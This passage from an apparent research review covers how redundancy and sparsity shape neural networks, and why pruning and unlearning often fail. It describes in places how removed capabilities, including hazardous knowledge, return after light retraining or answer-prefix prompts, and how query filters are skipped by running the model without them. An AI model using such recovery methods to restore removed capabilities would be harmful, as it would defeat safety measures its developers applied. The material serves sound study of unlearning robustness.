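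- **L2:** each unit adds 1/k + 1/k, so the total is 2 for any k. This penalty is indifferent to the number of units.
- **L1 with strength m:** each unit adds 2m/√k, so the total is 2m√k, which rises with k.

The sum of the dropout and L1 penalties is lowest at

k = ((p/q)/m)^(2/3).

With m = 1/8, the formula gives 4 units at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 it gives 0.92, so the best whole number is 1.

| Units k | Dropout penalty at p = 0.5 | L1 penalty | Total at p = 0.5 | Total at p = 0.1 |
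|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The minimum at p = 0.5 is shallow. The loss is 0.77 with three units and 0.76 with five, so training could easily settle on either. An L1 penalty eight times as strong (m = 1) brings the best number of units back down to one.

L1 also affects how many functions a unit performs. Suppose two hidden units pass two inputs on to two outputs. With one unit per input, the network needs four weights of size 1, for an L1 total of 4. If the hidden layer is rotated by 45 degrees, the network computes the same outputs with eight weights of size 0.71, for a total of 5.66. The dropout and L2 penalties are the same in both cases, so in this example only L1 discourages units that mix the two inputs.

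The direction of the effects is more believable than the number 4, because the calculation is heavily simplified. It holds the output at exactly 1, although both penalties would also shrink it, and it assumes equal shares, although L1 alone would put everything in one unit. It also leaves out thresholds and other functions competing for the units. If any one copy were enough, the risk of losing the function would fall as p^k, much faster than 1/k.

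### An L1 penalty without dropout

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained networks on five arithmetic tasks at once. Given two binary numbers a and b, each network had to produce a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) in separate blocks of its output. Each network had three hidden layers of 300 units and 194,700 weights in total. They compared L1 regularization strengths of 0, 1, 5 and 10, with 30 training runs for each.

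To find which weights served a task, they set each weight to zero individually and measured how much the task's output changed. They then kept the quarter of each layer's weights with the largest effects, leaving out any with practically no effect, and set all the others to zero at once. Without an L1 penalty, the kept weights performed the task only partly. With a penalty of strength 1, a similar number of weights performed it much better. At strength 5, far fewer weights performed it nearly as well as the full network.

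The researchers also scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on one task, from 0 for a weight that matters equally to all five tasks to 1 for a weight that matters to only one. A weight that matters equally to just two tasks scores 0.375. They averaged these scores, counting more important weights more heavily. The median average for the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 without the penalty, 0.481 at strength 1 and 0.883 at strength 5. Doubling the strength to 10 did not raise it further (0.874).

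The first layer stayed much less specialized, and many of its weights still served several tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features that all the tasks can use, and that the tasks' requirements become easier to separate after several nonlinear steps. Removing one task from such a network would be easier in the later layers.

An L2 penalty produced larger sets of weights, lower accuracy and less specialization in the deeper layers. L1's advantage is not always this clear. When Lange and colleagues grouped units by similarity, L1 raised the modularity score only weakly, perhaps because their L1 and L2 networks ended up about equally sparse. The amount of sparsity also seems to matter. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman connected two dense subnetworks that had to communicate to solve a task. The subnetworks took on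 different functions only when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

Shi and colleagues tested whether a set of weights was sufficient by keeping it and silencing the rest. The silenced weights might have been sufficient too, so this test doesn't detect backups. Scoring weights one at a time also misses interchangeable ones, as in the example of units A and B, and the paper acknowledges that its method may overlook redundant pathways. Finding backups would require deleting the selected weights and checking whether the remaining ones can still do the task.

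The separation between tasks was also modest. In another experiment, the researchers gave one task five times the weight of the others during training. They then compared how well each kept set performed on its own task and on the other four, with the full network's accuracy on each task counted as 1. Even in the more selective networks, the difference was only 0.16 to 0.19. Part of the reason is that accuracy here is the share of correct binary digits, and guessing gets many right.

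The researchers rebuilt a(a + b) without retraining by feeding the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights. At strengths 5 and 10, this did at least as well as the full network. Deleting the weights for a(a + b) while keeping addition and multiplication would therefore leave the parts needed to rebuild the deleted task, even if no unit had a copy of it. This is not self-repair, however, because the researchers had to connect the parts by hand.

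### Transformers with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI imposed a much harsher limit by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. Their sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. At each point where they also limited activity, they kept only the largest quarter of the activations. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many units uses up scarce connections.

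The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model fixed at its average activity. When sparse and ordinary models had the same general prediction error, the sparse models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections.

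The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in an early layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy the mark's type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, deleting only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task became much worse. A complete spare copy elsewhere in the model or strong self-repair would have prevented this, so the result is fairly good evidence that the circuits had no full backup. Of the experiments on sparse networks discussed here, this one comes closest to the test that a removal method needs.

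Deleting the four main components of the quotation-mark circuit could disrupt other behavior, because the circuit uses only nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the model and the others may serve different functions. Only some components responded to a single concept across all kinds of code. For harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

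Some redundancy also remained under the sparsity constraint. In the circuit that determines how many brackets should close a list, one attention layer writes the nesting depth into a channel of the residual stream, and the next attention layer writes a closely correlated signal into the same channel. Setting the second signal to zero raised the prediction error on general code by 0.004 nats. Replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first raised the error by only 0.0007 nats, so the second layer mostly amplifies the existing signal and adds little new information.

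The researchers simplified the circuit by deleting the second signal and scaling up the first. Without the scaling, the first layer would not fully replace the second. The two layers behave like the units in the calculation above, which each supply part of a sum, and not like units A and B, either of which is enough on its own.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

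A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can understand a substantial fraction of the individual weights that remain, far more than in ordinary models. But even when people understand what a connection does, other parts of the network could still take over its function if it were removed.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues list dropout in their training recipes. Both studies therefore show the effects of sparsity when nothing in training encourages redundancy.

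### Noise that separates tasks

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) found that noise can sharpen the boundaries between tasks, though one might expect it to blur them. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each with one input and one output. Such a network can keep the four computations separate throughout, but the networks trained without noise mixed them in early layers and separated them later.

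The researchers then added random noise to each unit's output during training. They varied how the size of the noise depended on the unit's activity h and checked whether the connections fell into four clusters.

| Noise | Variance | Noise relative to the signal if activity quadruples | Four clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | σ² | Falls to a quarter | No |
| Poisson-like | σ²h | Falls to half | Yes |
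| Multiplicative | σ²h² | Unchanged | Yes |
| Dropout at p = 0.05 | About 0.05h² | Unchanged | Yes |

Dropout acts like multiplicative noise because switching off a very active unit causes a larger error than switching off a weak one. Most experiments use σ = 0.1, which gives multiplicative noise a variance of 0.01h², so even this low dropout rate adds more noise.

Qian and colleagues showed that noise in a hidden unit adds a loss equal to the noise variance times the unit's squared outgoing weights. With additive noise, this loss doesn't depend on the unit's activity, so it is an ordinary L2 penalty, which doesn't favor either mixed or separate streams. With multiplicative noise in a linear network, the loss reduces to a product of squared incoming and outgoing weights, which is the penalty Mianjy and colleagues derived for dropout, except for the factor in front.

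That penalty did not separate the streams in a linear network. As in the toy model of superposition, spreading an input over two units halves that input's error but causes false signals in the other output. Without thresholds, those false signals add exactly as much error as the spreading removes.

Thresholds break this tie because a unit that applies a threshold to the sum of two inputs loses information about each, so the next layer can't recover them by a simple rotation. This is probably part of why the nonlinear networks kept the streams apart, although the mathematics for that case is only approximate. It predicts a weaker effect for units whose output levels off at high activity, and networks with such units did form less distinct clusters.

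Noise can therefore separate unrelated tasks and still favor copies of units within each task. A connection from another task's stream adds noise but no useful signal. Units that carry the same signal have independent noise, so averaging k of them reduces the noise variance to 1/k of its value for one unit. This holds for all the kinds of noise in the table, including additive noise, which does not separate the tasks.

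Another of the study's experiments produced this arrangement. A linear network with 32 hidden units had to pass on four inputs, only one of which was active at a time. With Poisson-like noise, the hidden layer divided into four groups, one for each input, and all the units stayed in use, so each input had an average of eight units when one could have done the job. Even a linear network formed groups here because the inputs were never active together. An L1 penalty, tested without noise and with inputs that could be active together, made the connections sparse but did not form groups.

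The groups also followed the structure of the task. When the researchers changed the task so that two of the functions first had to combine their inputs, those two shared a group in the first layer, which had three groups, and separated in the later layers, which had four. Deleting the shared group would damage both functions, however well the later layers separated them.

Stronger noise produced clearer clusters but raised the error, even when the noise was turned off for testing. Qian and colleagues avoided some of this added error by replacing the noise with a fixed penalty on the product of a unit's squared activity and squared outgoing weights. That penalty also produced clusters if there was enough training data. The amount required grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. Once the clusters had formed, these networks were more robust to multiplicative noise than networks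 trained with an L2 penalty. But the study did not delete any units, so we don't know how many units in a cluster a network could lose.

### Limited connections and noise together

An earlier study of a simpler kind of network, *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (2023), did combine noise with a limit on connections. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang simulated networks of on-off nodes, each of which could take input from only a few others (at most three in an eight-node example). At every step, each node had about a 1% chance of being flipped by noise. The researchers improved the networks by random mutation and selection instead of gradual weight changes.

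In one experiment, 150 populations of networks evolved to compute simple logical functions. In more than 80% of cases, the network's answer was wrong less often than a single node flipped, and the median network reduced errors nearly tenfold. In an eight-node example, each node ended up holding either the answer or its opposite. When a task combined several functions, the networks tended to form separate modules, each with its own error-correcting code.

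To test robustness, McCourt and colleagues permanently damaged the networks by changing entries in the nodes' rules or adding and removing connections, then checked whether the networks still worked when run without noise. Networks with error-correcting codes survived three rule changes in a row about as often as the others survived one. A limit on connections therefore doesn't prevent backups if the noise makes them valuable enough.

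This is the clearest example of modules with copies inside them, but the system is very different from a trained language model. The damage test compared networks that had developed codes with networks that had not, rather than tighter limits with looser ones. Evolution by mutation may also favor robustness by itself, because a fragile network is more likely to break when it mutates.

### Groups of neurons that compete

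Unlike dropout, which silences units at random, competition silences them according to the input. If the same group of neurons is always off when the picture shows a dog, that group gets little or no training signal from pictures of dogs.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into four groups of neurons. For each image, only the group with the strongest overall activity stayed on. They added two terms to the loss, neither of which used the image labels. One rewarded a clear winner, and the other rewarded using all the groups about equally often.

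On photographs from 100 classes, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The winning group now provided 0.649 nats of information about the class, compared with 0.036 in the ordinary network, where the groups were arbitrary blocks of neurons. Similar classes, such as different kinds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

Those numbers measure selectivity, but Rossigneux and Haroun also deleted the groups one at a time. They assigned each class to the group that responded most strongly to it most often, and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

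| Network | Layer | Loss on the deleted group's own classes | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing groups | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 |
| Competing groups | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 |

Competition clearly made the damage more specific in the third layer. In the second layer, it made groups about 18 times as informative about the class, but the difference between the two kinds of loss rose only from 10.6 to 11.0 points. The ratio of the two losses improved from 1.5 to 2 because total damage was lower with competition. Still, judging by selectivity would greatly overestimate how much easier it became to remove a set of classes.

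Deleting a group also left its classes with more than half of their accuracy on average, given an overall accuracy of nearly 60%. Other groups may have served as backups, or many images of a class may never have used its main group, since that group only had to win more often than any other. Deleting pairs of groups and tracking which group handled each image would help distinguish these explanations.

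The researchers also trained a version with the same extra loss terms but with every group on. Its groups still looked specialized, but they worked poorly when only the winner stayed on, because they had learned to rely on each other during training. Networks trained with one active group did worse when the other groups were switched on, because the extra groups interfered. In a single run, switching on all the groups in the second layer lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%. With competition in both the second and third layers, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 36.2%. A network trained with dropout, by contrast, runs with all its units on.

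Like the L1 penalty, competition worked better in later layers. In one set of runs, it lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2% when applied to the first of the three layers, but did not lower it when applied to the second or third. The study did not combine competition with random dropout of single neurons. That combination could produce copies within each group but not across groups, so deleting a whole group would remove its copies too.

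### The missing experiment

The clusterability study by Filan and colleagues comes closest to a joint experiment on dropout and sparsity in ordinary networks. In it, dropout made networks clearly more clusterable mainly when the researchers also pruned them.

L1 had a different effect from pruning. It made networks more clusterable before pruning but not after it, and the pruned L1 networks were the only kind that ended up no more clusterable than they had been before training. But Filan and colleagues used L1 and dropout only in separate networks, as did Lange and colleagues. Pruning also began only when training was nearly complete, after dropout had already shaped the network. A sparsity constraint present from the start might have prevented some copies from forming.

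| Study | Sparsity constraint | Noise or dropout | Test after training | Test for backups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | L1 penalty | None listed | Keep a task's weights, silence the rest | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Few nonzero weights, limited activity | None listed | Keep only the circuit, or delete only the circuit | Yes, for full copies outside the circuit |
| Qian and colleagues | L1, in separate runs | Several kinds of noise, dropout at 0.05 | Clusters in the connections, tolerance of noise | No |
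| McCourt and colleagues | Few inputs per node | Random flips | Codes, damage from mutations | Indirectly |
| Rossigneux and Haroun | One active group per layer | No random dropout | Information about classes, deletion of single groups | No |
| Filan and colleagues | Pruning, or L1 in separate runs | Dropout at 0.5 | Clusters in the connections | No |

No published study appears to have varied both the strength of a sparsity constraint and the dropout rate, and then deleted units to count the backups. The five arithmetic tasks would be a good first test because the functions are known and the networks are small. For every combination of L1 strength and dropout rate, researchers could search for the smallest set of units whose deletion makes the network fail at one task, and record the damage to the other four. These results would indicate how many units are involved in the task and how much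 the other tasks depend on them.

If the calculation at the start of the section is roughly right, the sets should grow with the dropout rate and shrink with the L1 strength. Dropout and L1 can both lower accuracy, so the comparison would have to use networks that perform equally well before any deletion. Otherwise a task could seem easy to remove only because the network had barely learned it.

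## Removal experiments: what redundancy does to pruning and unlearning

*Machine unlearning* means removing a capability or a piece of knowledge from a network after training. Pruning methods do this by deleting units. Most other methods retrain the network until it fails on the unwanted material. Both approaches usually use a *forget set* of examples of what the network should lose and a *retain set* of examples of what it should keep.

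Many methods can stop a network from giving an unwanted answer, but far fewer can keep that answer from returning after a little more training. Redundant copies are one possible reason it returns, though several other causes can have the same effect.

### Pruning step by step

The selective pruning method in *Dissecting Language Models* works like this:

1. Run the model on both datasets and record the average absolute activity I of each neuron.
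2. Give each neuron the score I_forget / (I_retain + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
3. Set the neurons with the highest scores to zero.
4. Test the pruned model on both datasets.
5. Score the remaining neurons again and repeat, until the model has lost enough of the unwanted capability or too much of everything else.

Suppose one neuron has an average activation of 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on other text, while another averages 0.6 and 0.5. They are equally active on code, but the first scores 6 and the second 1.2, so the method deletes the specialized neuron early and the mixed one late.

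Pochinkov and Schoots used this method to remove coding ability from several language models, deleting 2% of the feed-forward neurons in each round. In Meta's 2022 model OPT-6.7B, when accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. When accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%, the drop on general text was 20%. Coding ability declined fairly steadily as they deleted more neurons, so no small group of neurons seems to have been responsible for all of it.

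### What the scores miss

Scores based on single deletions miss interchangeable copies such as units A and B. Activity scores partly avoid this problem, because every copy that is active on code scores highly. But they still miss a backup that stays inactive until the main component is removed.

Scoring the neurons again after each round of deletion can catch such a backup, because it may have become active by then. Pochinkov and Schoots rescored for this reason, citing the Hydra effect, and got slightly better results than when they used only the original scores. The improvement was small, which suggests that quiet backups were not the main obstacle in these models. Conditional co-ablation looks for these backups more directly.

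A removal can fail if it misses even one copy. Suppose five copies can each sustain a capability, and a search finds each copy with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It finds all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the capability survives in 41% of attempts. The search would succeed 81% of the time with two copies and 48% with seven. To find all five in 90% of attempts, it would have to find each one with probability 0.98.

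The independence assumption probably fails in real searches, for two reasons. Copies resemble each other, so a search that misses one is likely to miss the others for the same reason. But a search that rescores after each deletion gets easier as it goes on, because once four copies are gone, the capability depends on the fifth and scoring can detect its importance.

Self-repair distorts the test in step 4 as well, because it hides part of what the deleted neurons did. The score also doesn't distinguish neurons that promote the unwanted output from counterweights, which oppose it, so pruning can delete a counterweight and strengthen the capability.

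### Several sets of neurons for one fact

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) began the most direct search for copies of stored facts. They first identified the neurons that contribute most to the right answer in sentences such as "The capital of Tanzania is ___". Among these they found groups that they called *degenerate knowledge neurons*. Suppressing some members of such a group barely lowers the probability of the right answer, but suppressing all of them lowers it a lot. The name comes from biology, where "degeneracy" means that different structures can perform the same function.

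The researchers distinguish degeneracy from plain redundancy because each neuron may also hold other facts. Deleting a neuron could damage those facts while leaving the target fact intact. They found groups of degenerate neurons in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in two multilingual models, so storing a fact once per language does not fully explain the copies.

Testing sets of every size would take too long, so Chen and colleagues tested only pairs. In a follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), they allowed larger sets. They grouped neurons with strong connections between them and kept the groups that could express the fact on their own. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's sets lowered the probability of the right answer by 9% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 56%. Most of the drop came when the last set was suppressed, as expected if any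 one set is enough to express the fact.

In the same comparison, suppressing both neurons in the earlier method's pairs lowered the probability by only 0.9%, so those pairs hardly mattered. The larger sets are better evidence for copies, though 44% of the original probability remained after the researchers suppressed them all. Either the search missed some of the neurons involved, or other parts of the model compensated.

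The experiment also doesn't show whether the surviving sets already helped produce the fact before the deletion or began to only afterward. Distinguishing these possibilities would require measuring each set's direct effect in the intact model and again after the deletion.

### What mixed units cost

Even when a search finds every unit relevant to a skill, removing those units can harm other skills that use them. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) examined neurons in a small Gemma model while it solved math and programming problems. Two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords were also active on numbers. Two examples don't show how common such overlap is, but the researchers concluded that pruning would harm the model's other abilities and looked for gentler methods.

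The unlearning method Neuron Adjust changes a neuron's value only when that value is more typical of the unwanted skill than of the wanted one. A second method, Key Space Detection, leaves the neurons unchanged. It records the average and spread of each neuron's activity in a layer on the unwanted skill, and uses these to define a box of typical activity patterns. When a new question produces a pattern inside the box, the system stops and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

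For most tasks, Key Space Detection lowered performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. Blocking a skill this way takes little compute, but the skill remains in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the check regains it immediately.

*CLUE* (2025) keeps the mixed units and retrains them. It separates "forget neurons", which serve only the unwanted material, from "conflict neurons", which also serve material the model should keep, and trains the conflict neurons on both datasets. Afterward there were fewer conflict neurons and more forget neurons. The retraining had apparently reduced the overlap between the neurons serving the two functions, which should make the unwanted function easier to delete.

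In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) directly tested whether mixing causes collateral damage. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, using a method that pushes knowledge of biology into a few chosen units. The share of training steps that used this method varied across the models, from none to all. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model, none of which used information about the chosen units.

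When unlearning removed the same amount of biology knowledge, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model under two of the three methods. Under the third, the ordinary model lost 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, but the error ranges overlapped. The data and unlearning methods were the same for every model, so the difference came from the models.

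It is less certain that mixing alone was responsible. Wybitul and colleagues measured how far apart the two kinds of text were in the final layer's activity, not how many functions each unit carried, and they acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties. The training probably also concentrated biology in fewer units, which would change both the number of units per function and the number of functions per unit.

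### Relearning after pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned small language models from 2019 that they had fine-tuned to label names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models on the labeling task. The table gives F1 scores for all types of name. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are right.

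| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT's recovery from almost nothing in two epochs (passes through the training data) could have happened without leftover copies. The original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so the model relearned the task about as fast as it had first learned it. The retraining data also included place names, so the model could have learned them afresh using its general knowledge of English.

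In DistilGPT2, deleting the supposed place-name neurons did much less harm than deleting the same number at random, so the ranking evidently hadn't identified the neurons that the task depended on. The model recovered slowly after random pruning, which Lo and colleagues interpret as a sign that quick recovery is specific to concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that random pruning left more damage to repair.

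In the last layer of DistilBERT, the share of surviving neurons that responded strongly to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while in layer 4 it rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons that picked up the concept tended to have responded to related words before. One originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs it still responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", but also to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

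If such neurons also serve both functions, relearning produces mixed units, and removing the concept a second time would damage the network's other functions more than the first removal did. But these measurements are of the neurons' activity, which is a poor guide to their importance.

Pruned models often recover quickly, even when the pruning was meant only to shrink them. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026) pruned models specialized for math and code. Fine-tuning restored much of the lost performance at every level of pruning, especially in the most heavily pruned models. A trained network still has a great deal of general structure after pruning, and a capability may be easy to rebuild from that structure whether or not a copy of the capability survived.

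### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning methods that retrain a model can fail even when there are no backup units, because they may leave the original units intact. The simplest of these methods is *gradient ascent*, which runs training in reverse on the forget set so that the model gets worse at it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated each neuron's influence on the right answer before and after unlearning with this and similar methods, by multiplying the neuron's activity by the gradient.

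Most unlearning methods strengthened the neurons that opposed the right answer more than they weakened the neurons that supported it. If they had erased the knowledge, the supporting neurons should have lost influence. Suppose those neurons add 5 to an answer's score. Unlearning can bring the total to zero by removing that support or by training other neurons to subtract 5. In the second case, later training that weakens the opposition by 3 restores 3 of the original 5 points. These opposing neurons resemble the counterweights found in ordinary models, except that unlearning created them.

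To test whether the knowledge could return, the researchers removed facts about celebrities from Llama-3.2 3B, which had originally answered 92% of the questions correctly. They then retrained the unlearned models either on a tenth of the forgotten facts or on ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts. The table shows accuracy on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining on a tenth of the facts | After unrelated instructions |
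|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 68% | 17% |
| Gradient ascent plus normal training on the retain set | 0% | 48% | 33% |
| RMU, which scrambles internal activity on the forget set | 0% | 53% | 14% |
| Yang and colleagues' method, which penalizes new opposition | 0% | 15% | 13% |

Random guessing would score about 33% on these questions, so the last column is weak evidence of whether facts returned. The 68% for gradient ascent is much stronger evidence. Learning where one celebrity comes from doesn't reveal where another does, so the model must have kept most of these facts. In a second model, Qwen-2.5 3B, unrelated instructions alone brought accuracy after gradient ascent back to 64%. The new method's low scores are consistent with the idea that opposition makes forgotten facts easy to recover.

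Other studies reached similar conclusions without looking for opposing neurons. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers asked an unlearned model for the name of a fictitious author and supplied the beginning of the answer, up to the word "is". The model completed it with the right name about as reliably as before unlearning, with a leakage score of 0.9. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the usual opening of the answer rather than the name. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning barely changed internal activity in the first two thirds of a model's layers, with sharp divergence only near the end. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that methods intended to remove knowledge instead suppress it, and that the forgotten material in a prompt acts as a signal to answer badly.

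Deleting units can hide knowledge without erasing it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a model that dated the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427". After pruning, it answered "the 15th century". But the first token of its old answer still ranked third among candidates for the next token, and the model still picked the exact date from a list. A test that counts only the model's top answer would record this as lost knowledge.

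### Reading the knowledge from the weights

In a large model, researchers have to infer hidden knowledge from behavior or activity. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks small enough that researchers could read this knowledge directly from the weights. Each network learned to recognize whether all the inputs in at least one of several combinations, called clauses, were on. Some neurons detected particular clauses, and others canceled false positives.

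The researchers used three methods to remove one clause from each network. The first was gradient ascent. The second was subtracting a *task vector*, the change in the network's weights when it trains on the clause. The third was *distillation*, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate the old one (the teacher), here without any examples of the unwanted clause. They then retrained every network for up to 60 epochs and recorded when it could again detect the clause at least 80% of the time.

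| Removal method | Retrained on the removed clause | Retrained only on other clauses | Distance from the original weight pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Back after 7 epochs | Back in 46% of runs, typically after 37 epochs | 0.002 or less |
| Task vector | Back after 10 epochs | Back in 83% of runs, typically after 14 epochs | 0.017 or less |
| Distillation | Back after 17 epochs | Never back | About 1 |

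The distance is 0 when the weights point in the same direction as before and 1 when they are unrelated. Gradient ascent and task vectors had therefore barely changed how the weights encoded the clause, even though the networks no longer detected it. Retraining on other clauses restored detection without showing the networks any examples of it.

After removal by task vector, on average more than 90% of the weight change during retraining was along the line of the original removal. Random drift would not do this, so Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining tends to reverse the removal. However, the weights for intact clauses moved in much the same way, so the reversal was not specific to the missing clause.

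### Same outputs, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) separated a model's behavior from the weights that produce it. They trained one language model on English and Korean text and another, the *oracle*, on English only. Because the oracle never learned Korean, it served as the standard for perfect removal. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were practically indistinguishable. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the oracle.

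Finally, they fine-tuned all three on Korean. The model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the network that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division. Perfect behavior on the forget set therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the capability.

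Oracles are rarely available, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers that had undergone ordinary unlearning. As before, students trained from random starting weights to imitate these teachers relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than the teachers did. A student copies its teacher's outputs on the training data, and hidden knowledge and idle backups don't affect those outputs, so the student can't copy them.

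By the same reasoning, distillation can't remove an ability the teacher still shows. In the arithmetic test, the teacher that had unlearned with RMU answered 6.8% of the forgotten problems and only 62% of the retained ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher. Students of the RMU teacher resisted relearning less well than the other students, but better than that teacher did.

Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

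damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

where β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a random addition. Distillation then repairs the wanted behavior. More damage makes relearning slower but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. It damages all the weights, so nobody has to find the copies first.

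### Telling the explanations apart

A capability that survives removal, or soon returns, could do so for at least four reasons, which call for different tests.

| Explanation | What remains after the removal | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | Other units that already carried the function | Delete sets of units separately and together |
| Self-repair | Later components that respond to the loss | Hold those components at their original outputs during the deletion |
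| Suppression | The original units, with others opposing them | Weaken the opposition, supply the start of the answer, or retrain on unrelated data |
| Ease of retraining | General structure that helps with many tasks | Compare relearning with a model that never had the capability |

The explanations can overlap. A backup that responds to the loss of the main component is a form of self-repair, and a surviving copy speeds relearning even if the model no longer uses it.

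The experiments on place names could not separate any of these because they lacked the control in the last row. The work on degenerate knowledge neurons tested sets together but did not hold the surviving sets fixed, so it supports only some kind of backup. Lee and colleagues had the right control for ease of retraining. The oracle's learning curve shows how fast a model learns Korean from scratch, so the bilingual model's faster relearning must come from something left in its weights. Their experiment doesn't show whether that was a spare copy or the original with its output suppressed.

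Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest suppression, but they can't rule out backups, because a gradient-based score can miss a dormant backup. The two-layer networks provide the clearest evidence for suppression, because the researchers could see that the original weights were still in place.

Comparisons between unlearning methods also need a common starting point, because a model that has forgotten less will seem to recover sooner. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) brought models to about 40% accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge before trying to restore that knowledge. Its method, which changes only the parts of the model that affect the unwanted answers, generally slowed recovery under the stronger attacks, but the knowledge still came back with enough retraining.

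None of these relearning experiments compared networks that differed only in dropout, so they show that removal often fails, but not how much of the failure comes from redundancy that dropout created.

### When redundancy is no barrier

Suppose all five copies of a coding function are specialized, so that each is active only on code. All five then get high scores, and deleting them together removes nothing else. Redundancy makes the search longer and a partial deletion useless, but deleting every copy harms other abilities only if the copies also contribute to them.

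Some removals have done little damage to a model's other abilities. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large (2019), and the share of toxic comments it generated fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. Its perplexity, the effective number of words it chooses between, rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2 7B (2023), they deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. Toxic comments fell from 1.5% to none, while the score on a general-knowledge test fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. Pruning an image classifier lowered its accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero and its accuracy on the other classes from 89.8% to 89.4%.

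These tests all took place right after pruning. The researchers suspected that deleting neurons removes a behavior more thoroughly than other methods do, but they couldn't check because retraining was too expensive. The toxicity results also measure what the models tended to write, not what they could still write with a different prompt or more training.

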